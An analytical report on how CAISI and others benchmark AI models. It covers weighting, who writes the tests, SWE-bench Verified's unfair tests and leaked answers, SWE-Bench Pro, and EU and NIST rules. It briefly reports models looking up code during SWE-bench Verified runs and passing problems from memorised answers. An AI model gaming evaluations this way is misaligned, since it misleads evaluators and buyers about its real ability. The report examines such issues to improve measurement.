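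CAISI gives equal weight to each of five domains (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. This keeps mathematics, which has three benchmarks, from counting more than the other domains. It also means that a benchmark that is alone in its domain carries a fifth of the total weight.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability at everything. This is a strong assumption for DeepSeek V4, which nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but got less than half of GPT-5.5's score in hacking. A company that wants a model for algebra would learn more from the three mathematics scores than from the rating.

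### A worked example

CAISI has not published its fit without the OpenAI tests, but the nine published scores allow a rough check. The calculation below uses a simple average weighted by CAISI's domain weights instead of CAISI's own fit. The last column is GPT-5.5's lead on each test multiplied by that test's weight.

| Test | Weight | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 | Lead (points) | Contribution to overall lead |
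|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 1/5 | 71% | 32% | 39 | 7.8 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 1/5 | 79% | 46% | 33 | 6.6 |
| PortBench | 1/10 | 78% | 44% | 34 | 3.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1/10 | 81% | 74% | 7 | 0.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 1/10 | 96% | 90% | 6 | 0.6 |
| FrontierScience | 1/10 | 79% | 74% | 5 | 0.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 1/15 | 100% | 97% | 3 | 0.2 |
| SMT 2025 | 1/15 | 99% | 96% | 3 | 0.2 |
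| PUMaC 2024 | 1/15 | 96% | 96% | 0 | 0.0 |
| Total | 1 | | | | 20.0 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 leads its Chinese rival by about 20.0 percentage points. Without FrontierScience and SWE-bench Verified, the two tests linked to OpenAI, the lead grows to about 22.8 points.

Nearly all of that change comes from SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI itself no longer uses because of its flaws. Removing FrontierScience alone raises the lead to just 20.1, because GPQA, the only natural science test left, has almost the same gap. Removing SWE-bench Verified alone raises the lead to 22.7, because PortBench, the only software engineering test left, has a gap of 34 points. The effect of removing a test therefore also depends on which test remains in its domain.

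CAISI's fit uses the odds of success on individual tasks, so its result could differ from a plain average, though the direction would probably be the same. GPT-5.5's overall odds of success were about 1.3 times DeepSeek V4's on FrontierScience and 1.5 times on SWE-bench Verified, the two lowest ratios among the eight tests where GPT-5.5 led.

The domain weights matter more than OpenAI's tests do. GPT-5.5 leads by 20.0 points in the weighted average, but would lead by 14.4 if all nine tests counted equally. CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2, each the only test in its domain, together account for 14.4 points of the weighted lead. Either set of weights is defensible, but a reader who sees only "1260" and "800" cannot tell how much the choice of weights contributed to the gap.

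### Did OpenAI's tests favour OpenAI?

Even with GPT-5.5's narrow lead on FrontierScience, OpenAI's test could still favor the model compared with a neutral test of the same ability. GPQA, which academics wrote and which also covers biology, chemistry and physics, allows a rough comparison. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 by 6 points on GPQA and by 5 on FrontierScience. If OpenAI's authorship had given its model a large advantage, the lead on FrontierScience should have been clearly bigger.

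CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment also reported scores for rival American models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better against Anthropic's models on GPQA, a test written by academics, than on OpenAI's own FrontierScience. GPT-5.5 led on GPQA with 95.5%, followed by Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 92.9% and Opus 4.8 at 90.9%. On FrontierScience, Mythos Preview scored 83.0%, Opus 4.8 scored 79.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 79.0%. Both Anthropic models also beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, by 6 points or more.

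These comparisons would not reveal a small advantage. Each model's score on FrontierScience has a standard error of about 3 points. If the errors are independent, even GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 is only about 1.3 times its own standard error, so CAISI could not be confident from that test alone that GPT-5.5 was better. In the May evaluation, OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-5.4 mini also scored 2 points more than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience, though it scored lower on every other test that CAISI ran on both. Chance is a likelier explanation than home advantage, because DeepSeek V4 had no such advantage and beat Opus 4.6 by the same 2 points.

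CAISI also used OpenAI's tests to compare costs. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model it found with similar ability and price to DeepSeek V4, so it compared what the two cost to run on tasks both had solved. The comparison used seven benchmarks, including FrontierScience and SWE-bench Verified, and DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five. CAISI listed this result among its key findings. In September 2025, it had found DeepSeek's best model more expensive than a comparable American one.

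### DeepSeek's choice of tests and CAISI's

DeepSeek's own published scores put V4 about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's tests placed it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The two estimates of DeepSeek's lag differ by about six months, and officials and investors use that lag to judge the race between the two countries.

A developer that picks which scores to publish can leave out the tests on which its model did badly. To avoid choosing tests based on the results, CAISI committed to its overall suite in advance. This is a good safeguard, but CAISI didn't say when it made the commitment or link to a public record of it. A record would have been useful because the suite had changed a good deal since December. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 by 3 to 7 points on the four tests that CAISI had also used on Kimi K2 Thinking. All three of its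 leads above 30 points were on tests that were not in the Kimi evaluation.

The change had a reasonable motive, since GPQA and all three mathematics tests were close to saturation by May, with the best models scoring above 90%. But newer, harder tests will also tend to show larger gaps between models.

The commitment covered the suite but not how CAISI presented it. One chart shows the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report beside a selection from CAISI's suite. According to the caption, DeepSeek V4 lags behind American models on the benchmarks in that selection. A reader who looks only at this chart sees DeepSeek's best results next to some of its worst. The full table, which shows a tie on PUMaC and near ties on the other mathematics benchmarks, is a fairer guide.

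The same disagreement came up over GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest coding model with public weights, but found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by less than 6 points on SWE-bench Verified but by 36 points on PortBench.

Contamination could explain this pattern, since SWE-bench Verified is public and PortBench is not. The difference between the tasks could also explain it. SWE-bench Verified involves repairing known faults in popular software, while PortBench involves rewriting whole programs in another language, and a model may be good at the first and poor at the second without having seen any answers. DeepSeek V4 did poorly on CTF-Archive-Diamond even though that test is public, which gives some support to this second explanation.

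A faulty setup could also have lowered DeepSeek V4's scores. To rule this out, CAISI ran the model on GPQA-Diamond and reproduced the score DeepSeek had published. It also used the settings DeepSeek recommends. For GLM-5.2, CAISI also adopted Z.ai's own instructions for mathematics problems; scores were 5% to 10% lower without them.

The GPQA check is a good use of a public test, and it would work equally well with a developer's test, but it covers only answering multiple-choice questions. On PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, the model works as an agent with tools, in a standard harness that CAISI gives every model, and with a fixed limit on how much text it can read and write. A model that uses those tools clumsily, or needs more text to reach an answer, will score lower on these tests even if its GPQA score is right. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, another agent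 test, tend to be lower than other evaluators' and suggests that its instructions, tools and text limit are the likely reason.

### Can outsiders check the largest gaps?

Outsiders cannot fully reproduce two of the three tests that produced the largest gaps in the DeepSeek V4 evaluation, which is one objection to it. PortBench is private to CAISI. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps the ARC-AGI-2 tasks from the public, though it calls the set "semi-private" because a few third parties may have seen them. The third test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, produced the largest gap. CAISI's later assessment describes it as a public benchmark.

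Even so, an outsider would struggle to reproduce the 39-point gap on CTF-Archive-Diamond. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on only some of the benchmark's 285 challenges and estimated the full score with its statistical model. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested GPT-5.5 with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off so that the model would not refuse to help with hacking. GPT-5.5 had practically the same score on this test in the May evaluation, so that result probably came from the same version. A university that ran the challenges on the ordinary GPT-5.5 might get refusals and a lower score.

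The objection affects the size of GPT-5.5's lead more than the ranking. If PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are excluded and the four remaining domains are weighted equally, GPT-5.5 leads by 13.4 points on a plain average. Excluding CTF-Archive-Diamond as well reduces the lead to 4.8 points. A reader who trusted only the tests that anyone can rerun in full would therefore conclude that DeepSeek was close behind. That reader would also rely much more on OpenAI, whose two tests would then make up half of the natural-science score and all of the software score.

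CAISI also has an interest in the results. It wrote two of the three tests with the largest gaps, and it answers to a commerce secretary who had celebrated its first results as proof of American dominance. NIST lists ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards among CAISI's official tasks. But the third test came from the ARC Prize Foundation, which is independent of both CAISI and OpenAI. DeepSeek V4 was 33 points behind on that test too, which makes it harder to dismiss the gap as CAISI's invention.

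GLM-5.2 has been tested on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from a neutral author in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks. CAISI reported scores of 21.4% for GLM-5.2 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5. Six days later, the joint report from UK AISI and CAISI gave GLM-5.2 24% on the same test, a change much smaller than the gap between the two models.

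Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives an outside estimate of the lag, using an index from the research group Epoch AI to compare GLM-5.3 with the leading closed models. Its estimate of six to seven months is close to the eight months that CAISI found for DeepSeek V4, though it concerns a later model and only hacking. The tests that DeepSeek chose for itself implied a lag of two months.

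## What happened after OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified?

CAISI kept using SWE-bench Verified after OpenAI, which had edited the test, stopped. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the test, which it said no longer measured progress in the most advanced models. CAISI ran the test on DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, published the score on May 1, and used the test again in July for GLM-5.2. OpenAI had advised other developers to switch to a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later in 2026 it estimated that about 30% of that test's tasks were broken and withdrew the advice.

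### How the tests decide whether a fix passes

The original academic benchmark, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), collected 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each problem starts from an issue, a user's report of a fault or missing feature, that the project's developers later resolved. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the developers' change, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue. Claude 2, the best model at the time, solved 1.96% of the problems.

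A model's edit is graded with unit tests, short programs that the project's developers wrote to go with their own repair. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the fault is fixed. Others pass both before and after the repair, and catch edits that fix one thing but break another. The edit must pass every test, and the model is not shown the tests.

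This works well when the report and the tests match. One user reported that a function in the algebra package SymPy crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and the test uses that expression. But another user complained that the machine-learning package scikit-learn ignored an option called "copy". The developers decided to retire the option, so their test checks for a warning with specific wording. The user's report doesn't mention a warning, so a model that repaired the code sensibly would fail the test.

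### How OpenAI chose the 500 problems

OpenAI hired 93 software developers who knew Python to look for such faults in 1,699 problems, drawn at random from the original set. Three developers separately rated each problem from 0 to 3 for how vague the report was and how likely the tests were to reject a good solution. OpenAI discarded a problem if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3. The developers marked 38.3% of the problems as too vague and 61.1% as having unfair tests. With other faults included, OpenAI discarded 68.3%, which left about 540. From these it chose 500, keeping as many of the hardest as it could and picking the rest at random.

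The 500 repairs were still fairly easy by human standards. The reviewers estimated that 196 would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes, and only 45 would take more than an hour.

The editing also doubled the score of OpenAI's own model, GPT-4o, from 16% on the original problems to 33.2% on the new set. The evidence mostly supports OpenAI against the charge that it made its own test easier. Scores rose within each band of difficulty, as expected if the reviewers had removed impossible problems and not just hard ones. OpenAI also published every rating, and two of the original academics, Jimenez and Yang, were co-authors. The company was using the test to track whether its models could act dangerously on their own, so a higher score was not simply good publicity.

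In a 2024 warning that later proved important, OpenAI said the benchmark's problems came from public code, so large models had probably seen some of them in training.

### What the 2026 audit found

By early 2026, the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company investigated whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

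| What the reviewers found | Share of the 138 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which insist on details that a good solution doesn't need | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for things the report never asked for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| All serious faults | 59.4% | 82 |

A problem from the code-checking tool Pylint has narrow tests. A user wanted the tool to read Python's type hints when it draws diagrams. The developers' fix happened to add a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. A solution that gives the same function a different name fails immediately.

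One SymPy problem has wide tests, which check more than the model is asked to fix. The developers had fixed three separate faults in one function with a single change, and their tests cover all three, but the benchmark gives the model the report of only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that fault and then failed the tests for the other two.

The audit also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI first noticed this in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning includes the fact that the web framework Django added this setting around version 4.1. A programmer familiar with Django's history might remember that too, so this isn't quite evidence of memorising the benchmark, but a model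 trained without that information would probably have failed.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the set. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per problem to try different ways of eliciting memorized details. All three produced details they could hardly have guessed. GPT-5.2 reproduced the core of one repair after a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function involved in another and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the report and the corrected line of code.

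GPT-5 could see the correct answers while it questioned the three models, so it could have leaked them. OpenAI used a second AI model to check for leaks in the strongest cases and reviewed the published examples by hand. The examples are convincing evidence that each model had seen some of the problems. But OpenAI didn't say how many, so nobody can work out how much of a given score came from memory.

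### How high could an honest score go?

The audit implies a rough ceiling for a model that had never seen the answers:

59.4% of 138 ≈ 82 flawed problems

82 ÷ 500 = 16.4%

100% − 16.4% = 83.6%

The best reported score was 80.9%, only about 13 problems below the ceiling. That ceiling assumes that no model can honestly pass any of the 82 flawed problems and that the other 418 are all sound. Both assumptions are doubtful. OpenAI described the flawed problems as extremely difficult or impossible, so a model might pass some with a lucky guess, and o3 may have passed some of them in some of its 64 runs. The reviewers also did not look at the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably, and some of those may have faults too, including tests so lax that they accept bad repairs.

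In July, CAISI published two scores above the ceiling, 89.6% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 87.1% for Opus 4.8. CAISI describes the score as the percentage of test cases passed, but it appears to have given no partial credit for incomplete repairs, since all-or-nothing marking of the 489 problems it used would produce the margins of error it printed for both models. If so, Mythos Preview solved about 438 problems. Even if all 11 problems that CAISI left out were flawed, the model must have passed about 20 that OpenAI's reviewers had judged flawed.

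Memory could explain this, and so could skill at guessing what a project's developers wanted. The reviewers may also have been too strict about some problems. The score alone can't separate these explanations, so a jump from 81% to 90% isn't necessarily a jump in programming ability.

### Who dropped or flagged the test?

CAISI did neither in its published results. In its note on the SWE-bench Verified scores, in both the May evaluation and the July assessment, CAISI warned only that they tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores. A reader would conclude that the scores were, if anything, too low. CAISI was evidently aware of contamination, since it called its own PortBench "uncontaminated". It had also already caught models looking up code during SWE-bench Verified runs.

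CAISI may have stopped using the test since then, but its publications don't settle the matter. NIST's list of them shows no evaluation of general ability after July. The joint report on Kimi K3 covered only hacking, and so did CAISI's September 17 assessment of GLM-5.3, which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.

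Inspect Evals still included SWE-bench Verified in June 2026, four months after the audit. The academics' SWE-bench website was also still offering the 500 problems "for reliable evaluation".

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the test "Flawed" but still gives scores for new models. CAISI could have added a similar label to its table in May with almost no effort.

The test is arguably worth keeping because it connects CAISI's newer results with its older ones, and without it the software score would rest on PortBench alone, which outsiders can't check. CAISI's statistical method also handles a problem that no model can pass fairly well. It assigns the problem a very high difficulty, and the models' ranking hardly changes.

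Leaked answers distort the results more, because a model that passes an unfair problem from memory is rated as more capable than one that fails it. OpenAI questioned only American models, so its audit can't show whether American or Chinese models benefit more from leaked answers.

### OpenAI as its own auditor

OpenAI was probably better placed than anyone else to find the faults. It could use o3's 64 runs to choose which problems to examine, and it could read GPT-5.2's reasoning, which provided the first clue about leaked answers. It could also pay for more than 800 expert reviews (six for each of 138 problems). Epoch AI, an outsider with fewer resources, had earlier been confident that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, partly because three people had already checked each one. OpenAI's figure of 16.4% is well above that, even though it counts only faults found among the 138 problems.

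But OpenAI also decided when the public would find out. It had warned about contamination in August 2024, and developers went on reporting scores for another 18 months. The February post doesn't give the audit's start date, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI published promptly or waited for a convenient moment. OpenAI also chose which rivals' models to test and which examples to print.

A company that stops using a test avoids any unflattering comparison on it. CAISI's scores don't suggest that OpenAI was avoiding a loss, since GPT-5.5 was 2 points ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in May, though newer Anthropic models had overtaken it by July. OpenAI's motives matter less for judging the faults themselves, because the Pylint and SymPy problems are public and any programmer can confirm that the tests are unfair. But outsiders can't check in the same way whether those motives influenced the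 timing or OpenAI's choice of a replacement.

### The replacement and its owner

Deng and Da (2025) introduced the new test, *SWE-Bench Pro*, for Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data to AI developers. It has 1,865 problems from 41 projects, and some would take a professional hours or days. The best models solved fewer than 45% when it came out. Scale AI has made 731 of the problems public and keeps the rest in two private sets. One of these comes from commercial software, and Scale AI publishes scores for it but not the problems.

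Scale AI has a conflict of interest as the benchmark's owner. Its customers have included OpenAI, Google and Meta, and Meta bought 49% of the company in June 2025, three months before the benchmark appeared. Meta therefore owns part of a company that holds secret problems that could be used to compare Meta with its rivals. The stake doesn't prove that Meta has seen the problems, but an outsider would need a record of everyone with access to rule it out.

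OpenAI based its February recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro on evidence about leaks. When it questioned models, it found fewer and milder cases than with SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete repair. OpenAI conceded that SWE-Bench Pro was not perfect but gave no count of unfair tests, although it had just measured that fault in SWE-bench Verified. Both benchmarks take their problems from the history of real projects, so SWE-Bench Pro probably had unfair tests too.

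The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, also moved to the new test. It announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its public dashboard would track the test's 731 public problems.

The best score on those problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that followed. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious problems. For each of these, AI agents ran the tests and read the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each problem. The agents and the researcher judged 200 of the 731 problems to be broken (27.4%), and the engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation.

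Press reports of the 30% figure trace back to this one audit. The Decoder highlighted a problem from the book catalogue OpenLibrary in which the instructions specify a single space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

If every broken problem were impossible, no honest score could exceed about 70%, but the best model had already reached 80.3%. Part of the excess comes from tests so lax that incomplete repairs pass. The engineers gave this as the main fault in 9.4% of the problems, and the agents in 4.1%. Even if those problems are counted as solvable, the ceiling is only about 75% to 77%. Models must therefore have passed some problems with unfair tests or instructions, as they had on SWE-bench Verified.

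### What can a public body do when the author leaves?

If CAISI had followed OpenAI's advice in February, it would have moved to a test with a larger share of known faults than SWE-bench Verified, and would have needed to move again within the year. OpenAI asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models, but did not name another ready-made replacement. CAISI merely runs SWE-bench Verified, so its use of the test does not oblige OpenAI to repair it.

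Other groups do some of the maintenance, but they don't all maintain the same set of problems. According to Epoch AI, the academics behind SWE-bench have fixed many problems that would not run properly. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 problems for technical reasons, while OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 and CAISI used 489. These differences probably change scores very little, and none of the repairs addresses the larger problem of tests that reject good solutions.

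CAISI could remove the flawed problems if it knew which they were. In 2024 OpenAI released its reviewers' ratings for every problem, but its February post identifies only a few of the 82 flawed ones. A public body could repeat the review to find the rest. If six engineers each spent an hour on every problem, reviewing the 138 problems would take about 830 hours, or close to six months of one person's time, and reviewing all 500 would take 3,000 hours.

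AI agents would make such an audit cheaper. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, agents and one researcher found most of what five engineers per problem had found, and the engineers agreed with the agents' choice of category in 74% of cases. A testing body that used OpenAI's agents would again depend on a developer, though its own engineers could check a sample.

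## What do laws, standards and official guidance say about who writes the tests?

European and American officials have written much about how to evaluate AI models but very little about who should write the benchmarks. The European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a legal role without naming any. Its voluntary Code of Practice calls for independent evaluators, but they may use a developer's test. American guidance is also voluntary, and the main document is still a draft. None of these documents requires a model to pass a developer's benchmark before release.

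### Benchmarks in the AI Act

The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it. Developers of models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate them and reduce the risks they find. Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which officials are to evaluate with technical tools "including indicators and benchmarks".

The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). This rule is easy to apply because a developer can estimate the figure in advance and nobody has to agree on a test. Article 52 lets a developer above the threshold argue that its model is an exception, and low benchmark scores would be obvious evidence to cite.

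The Commission can also put a smaller model in the stricter group, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. In deciding, it weighs the criteria in Annex XIII (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). They include the model's size, its training data, the computation used and, in point (e), benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities.

Neither Article 51 nor Annex XIII names a benchmark. The European Commission can name one later through delegated acts, which are rules it makes under authority the Act gives it. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the benchmarks should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and risk. A developer's own test could meet this demand for construct validity. For example, the Commission could adopt OpenAI's GDPval if it judged that the test predicts general ability well.

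Even then, no model would pass or fail. A high score would place more duties on the model's developer, so the developer would have a reason to want a low one. The same company has a reason to want high scores when it publishes them to attract customers.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Developers therefore make the first choice of tests. A developer might struggle to defend SWE-bench Verified as state of the art now that OpenAI has published the test's faults, but the Act leaves that judgement to the AI Office.

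Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. As adopted in 2024, it requires the Commission to work with organisations such as metrology and benchmarking authorities to encourage the development of benchmarks. This provision comes closest to a preference about who writes the tests, though it doesn't exclude anyone from writing them.

### A proposal for turning scores into a legal category

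The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published an outside proposal for deciding which models have high-impact capabilities. The study, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, applies principal component analysis to a set of existing benchmarks. The method starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, so one weighted sum, or a few of them, can capture most of the differences between models:

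C = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

The z's are a model's scores on k benchmarks, rescaled to a common average and spread. The w's are weights whose squares add up to 1, chosen to make C vary as much as possible across models. Officials could then look for models whose C is close to that of the most advanced ones.

The weights are calculated from the data, but they depend on which tests people choose to include. Suppose the set contains one coding test and one science test, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. Each gets the same weight. Officials then add two more coding tests, and all three coding tests have a correlation of 0.9 with one another and 0.5 with the science test. The analysis now gives each coding test a weight of about 0.54 and the science test 0.37, so coding accounts for 81% of the total weight.

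A developer that publishes many benchmarks for the same ability could therefore shift the measure even with no say over the rules. The study's method calls for a diverse set of benchmarks, which reduces this danger, but someone still has to decide what counts as diverse. The proposal does not bind the Commission.

### The Code of Practice asks for independent evaluators

The Commission released the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on July 10, 2025, to help developers comply with the Act. Signing is optional, and developers may show they comply in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects leading developers to test their models.

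That chapter, the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), names no benchmark. Developers who sign it accept that they will often have to use methods that are at least state-of-the-art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. Its third appendix requires evaluations to have internal validity (roughly, the result reflects the model's ability and not a fault in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (another team can obtain the same result). The Pylint problem in SWE-bench Verified, which rejects a good repair because a function has the wrong name, would fail the internal validity requirement. But a well-made test can meet all three requirements regardless of who wrote it.

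According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a separate rule requires developers who sign to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The evaluators need relevant technical expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. In return, the developer gives them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures.

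These conditions apply to the people who run the tests. An outside evaluator could meet all of them and still run Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment test on one of Anthropic's own models. The evaluator would run the test and report the result independently, but Anthropic would have decided which situations to test and what counts as misbehaviour.

Under the Code, a developer can skip the outside evaluation if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. That comparison rests partly on benchmark performance, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia article on the Code. Benchmark results can therefore help a developer avoid outside evaluation, which may be their main value to a company under the Code.

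The developer has to justify the exemption, so it will probably propose the benchmarks. A saturated test would help the developer, because two models that both score 95% look alike even if the newer one is far better at something dangerous that the test leaves out. The AI Office can dispute such a comparison and, if necessary, run its own evaluation of the model.

### NIST's draft on choosing a benchmark

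In the United States, the main guidance is NIST AI 800-2, which CAISI wrote for technical staff at outside evaluators and at companies that build or use AI. NIST released the initial draft on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. The international network of government testers was still citing that draft in July. As of early December, CAISI's list of publications at NIST included no final version, but the list is incomplete and also omits the January draft.

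CAISI has meanwhile moved on to other kinds of evaluation. NIST opened a new draft for comment on November 24 with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra help a model gives a person with a task, and "SI" stands for super intelligence.

The January draft has three parts: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Under Practice 1.1, evaluators should define what they want to learn, and under Practice 1.2, they should select benchmarks that meet that objective. An agency that wants a model to answer questions about pensions would first decide what a good answer looks like and then search for a test that measures it. Setting the objective first offers some protection against a developer's priorities, because the agency doesn't begin with whichever benchmarks developers report. The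 protection is weaker if the agency finds only developers' tests.

NIST says the draft reflects CAISI's experience of working with leading American AI companies, as well as research at NIST and elsewhere. The companies' experience is useful because they know a great deal about running benchmarks, but their products are also among those the guidance will help to compare.

### What commenters asked NIST to change

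In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers asked NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective. They drew on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They recommend running each task several times (they used five) and rewording the instructions to see whether the result changes.

Suppose two models each average 70% on 100 tasks. One always solves the same 70, and the other has a 70% chance on every task. If each task is attempted five times, the first model solves 70 tasks on all five attempts, but the second solves only about 17 that consistently (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). A buyer could plan around the first model's failures and would find the second much harder to trust. Yet both would get the same result if the government set a pass mark on the average score.

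The Princeton researchers also found that errors in the answer key of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, made models look overconfident, because agents lost marks for correct answers they were sure of. When the researchers used only tasks free of the known errors, almost every agent was better at predicting its own success. They urged NIST to treat the release of transcripts, the full records of what a model did during a test, as a prerequisite for judging safety. Transcripts could also help outsiders find faults in a test that its author had missed or had not disclosed.

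In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), joined by 17 other civil rights and civil society groups, asked NIST to include discrimination in the objectives for high-stakes uses and to have evaluators record whether a chosen benchmark can detect it. NFHA had tested whether language models steer home buyers by race when they recommend houses, and it argued that existing benchmarks were not designed to find this. It also argued that the most important decisions come at the start, when somebody defines what to measure.

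NFHA also ran into a practical problem with AI graders, warning that a company may withdraw the model that marks the answers, which breaks the evaluation. Most of Singapore's tests in Moonshot carry the same risk because Meta's and OpenAI's models mark them. NFHA also checked results manually and found invented content and faulty prompts that automated scoring had missed.

The civil rights groups asked NIST to put its own resources into public benchmarks for housing, lending, employment and other sensitive fields. Neither comment proposes a rule on who may write a benchmark, but if NIST agreed to this request, that would change who writes the tests in areas where developers have little commercial reason to write them.

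### Federal purchasing

A buyer as large as the US government could give a benchmark real force without a new law. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) announced on March 18 that CAISI had signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing and shared services for federal agencies. The agreement concerns USAi, a platform where federal staff can try out and adopt AI models. USAi already had an "AI Evaluation Suite", and GSA presented the platform as a way to explore models before deciding what to buy.

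GSA says CAISI will help it "select and interpret benchmarks" and test models in real federal work. The two agencies will also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. Neither announcement names a test or makes a score a condition of a contract, so the agreement has not yet brought any benchmark to the purchasing level of adoption.

The checklists could change that without any formal decision. If they mentioned a particular benchmark, purchasing officers might start asking every seller for a score on it, and a company without one would be at a disadvantage. Testing in real workflows is the more promising half of the agreement, because an agency that tries a model on its own forms and letters supplies the tasks itself instead of using a developer's.

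In one case, CAISI settled by contract who writes the tests. DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI released in October 2026, came out of a February 2025 research agreement with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose the subject. Experts curated 600 questions on chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses, and PhD-level reviewers checked them. Scale's policy head, Max Fenkell, said the questions are held out so that models cannot have seen them.

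Fenkell also said that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. This division of labour is sensible, but Meta owns part of Scale AI, and such a test might be used to evaluate Meta's models. Developers don't have to take DualChem. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House framework for testing models' hacking abilities is also voluntary.

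### The international guide for evaluators

The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is not binding. It came out on July 23, 2026, after the network's members met in Seoul, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The network wrote the guide for outside evaluators who use tests built by others, and it doesn't cover how to build new ones. A test's origin should matter a good deal to these evaluators, but the recommended checks concern the test itself. The network advises them to read some of the questions, consider whether they are varied, numerous and difficult enough, and look for contamination. It also advises them to judge a benchmark's claims by what they can learn about how it was built and validated and how others have used it. A careful evaluator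 would look up the author at this point, but the guide doesn't ask for a record of who wrote the test or paid for it.

A test's author can keep an advantage even when evaluators follow another of the network's recommendations. Evaluators often adjust their instructions to get the best performance out of a model, and the network advises them to do this on different questions from the ones used for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the score.

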